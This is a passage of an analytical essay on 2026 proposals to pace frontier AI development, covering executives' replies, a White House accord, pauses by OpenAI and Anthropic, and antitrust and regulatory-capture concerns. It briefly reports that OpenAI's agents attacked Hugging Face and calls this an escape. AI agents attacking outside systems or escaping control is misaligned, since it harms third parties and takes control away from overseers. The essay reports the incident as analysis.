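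The replies to Amodei's plan came within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the evaluator commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but wrote that the details needed work. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He was therefore describing a limit on deployment, while Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of the models. Neither Altman's nor Musk's answer fully endorsed the plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

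By Farrell and Rabin's test, these executives' public agreement that everyone should slow down reveals little about what each will do, because each would like the others to slow down. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is more informative, because it requires OpenAI to give up some secrecy, which a company planning a secret breach would want to keep.

Outside evaluation depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) argues that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and access is costly and inconvenient. That is one blogger's reading, but the companies clearly have an incentive to limit access. Restricting what an evaluator can see looks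 like ordinary security, so it is a much less visible breach than sending the evaluator away.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, the companies set up internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Those terms did not include a compute ceiling or a hold on releases. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors are not due until the end of December, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept their promise.

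Government pressure has worked faster when aimed at one company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in June 2026 that the US government had restricted Fable, a model Anthropic had just released, and in early July that it had lifted the restrictions. Afterwards, Anthropic and the White House were reportedly working on common benchmarks for judging how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is (Transformer, *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*). The government could evidently hold back a model at short notice, but it lacked an agreed rule for when to do so, which companies and officials can work out by talking.

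In August, the government and the leading companies met to settle how the government would review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rulebook stayed private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Without access to the rules, a company can't check whether its rivals are following them.

### Pauses by one company at a time

OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone beyond talk and held back work in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the September pause as a real competitive disadvantage and uses this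 to argue for common standards.

Anthropic disclosed its own delay the same day, having moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

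The delay lasts at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap. But smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model for capability research on its successors for 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

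These pauses show that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage without a rival's promise or a regulator's order. They are weaker evidence that it would keep a shared limit. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and each had private reasons for pausing. Stolen weights would hurt Anthropic before anyone else, and another escape by OpenAI's agents could ruin the company. Berkowitz also suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A shared limit matters most when a company would rather continue, and neither company has yet had to keep one under those conditions.

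Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had called the direction of Amodei's essay correct in September, but Google had not promised to hold back any of these models, so it broke no promise. Without a joint promise, Google's rivals had no agreed figure to cite and no agreed way to respond.

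By early December 2026, no group of frontier developers had announced a common cap on compute or a joint hold on releases. The latest proposals focus on capability rather than compute. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei considered a legal limit on the computing power that companies devote to improving capability, but he prefers one that would block models above a given level of capability unless they met matching safety standards. OpenAI also wants thresholds based on capability, but it has not explained what would happen to a company that crossed one without permission. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

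So the record contains no attempt to keep a compute cap by communication alone. The promises it does contain became vaguer as they covered more companies. The most specific restraint, Anthropic's six-week delay, binds only that company. The accord requires six companies to hire auditors.

### When keeping the limit is the offence

One reason for this pattern is that a specific joint promise may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Courts treat the clearest agreements of that kind as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. They judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight, a safety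 justification is unlikely to save a pact that a court puts in the per se category.

A safety defence may not help much in the second category either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful must take that argument to Congress, not to a court. AI developers who say that competition makes them careless would be making nearly the same argument.

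European law poses a similar problem. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement made the air dirtier, whereas a pacing agreement would aim to make AI safer, but the case shows that an agreement to limit technical development can count as a cartel even without price fixing.

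Competition law can therefore penalize companies for keeping the limit, whereas a sanction would usually penalize them for breaking it. Suppose the risk of lawsuits lowers each developer's payoff by an average of 1 a quarter while the cap lasts. In the base example, R falls from 3 to 2 and T from 5 to 4, because a developer that cheats is still party to the agreement that quarter. P stays at 1. The lowest discount factor at which the grim trigger works then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the legal risk lowers payoffs by 2 a quarter, R falls to 1, the same as P, and the developers gain nothing by agreeing.

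The communication that best sustains a limit also carries the most legal risk. Cooper and Kühn's players did best when they threatened to punish cheats, and the Sugar Institute's members did best when they met weekly to interpret their rules. A prosecutor would look for such threats and for the minutes of such meetings. Public statements of principle are legally safer but less effective at sustaining a limit.

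Without an exemption, each company may still slow down on its own and hope that others follow, as long as they do not agree to do so. Each may also admit evaluators, which Holland & Knight notes does not require coordination between competitors. Companies may together ask Congress for a limit that binds them all, but they may not hold back together until Congress acts. In 1990, the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new court appointments until the city raised their fees, even though they were seeking a change in public policy.

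Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety, according to ABC News. That is true for evaluators and for pauses by one company. But a common cap is one of the forms of coordination that Amodei thought would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions, and he is right about that.

Lawyers and developers have proposed several ways round the problem:

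- **Joint safety research.** Holland & Knight thinks a court would look more kindly on companies that invest together in safety while each sets its own timetable. That is lawful because it leaves out the shared limit.
- **An existing safe harbour.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint ventures gentler treatment, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.
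- **A new exemption.** Congress could permit agreements on named subjects, such as the size of training runs, under official supervision. The exemption would not bind competition authorities abroad.
- **A limit set by law.** If Congress or a regulator fixes the cap, the companies need no agreement with each other.

The last option also applies to companies that would never have signed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the Project's earlier plan put an international agreement first. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that laws can take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should work on voluntary standards in parallel. Until laws pass, a narrow antitrust exemption could let companies discuss compute ceilings and responses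 to breaches, with an official present and prices and customers off the agenda.

### Does pacing protect the companies that are ahead?

Many people suspect that leading developers want a slowdown because it would keep others from catching up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture. After the September essay, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that it was another bid for capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected to the November essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that rules designed for companies that can afford many lawyers let those companies write the rules and keep competitors out.

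Critics gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state rules. In his November essay, Amodei asks that federal law mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas the argument about AI is happening in public, before an audience that distrusts the industry. His point is fair for the essays but less so for the private rulebook of August. Supporters can also point out that Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Anthropic also partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its own model before any law required it.

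Whether a particular limit would protect the leaders depends on how it divides the compute, so none of these replies settles the question. Suppose company A has 100 units of compute, company B has 50, and a newcomer, C, has 10. If each may use 20% of its compute for capability research, A keeps ten times as much research compute as C. If each may instead use up to 15 units, C can use all 10 of its units and has a real chance to catch up. The critics would have a good case against the first rule and a much weaker one against the second.

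A capability threshold has a similar effect at first, since it stops the leader while followers can still approach. Once the followers reach the threshold too, everyone waits there, and the leader keeps its customers and revenue. Audit costs could also burden a small company that has just reached the threshold more than a large one that has been there for a year.

Other critics think pacing is too lenient on the leading developers. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would give incumbents no special right to build such systems, though they would keep the market for less powerful ones.

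The history of cartels makes it hard to dismiss entirely the charge that limits on AI protect incumbents. New competitors were among the biggest threats to cartels, and the more sophisticated cartels worked to keep them out. A limit on AI will also fail if newcomers can exceed it, so honest and self-serving limits may both include licences, inspections and controls on chips. A public body could make them easier to tell apart by setting the limit itself, admitting any company that accepts the same terms, and requiring the leaders to give up more compute than the companies behind them.
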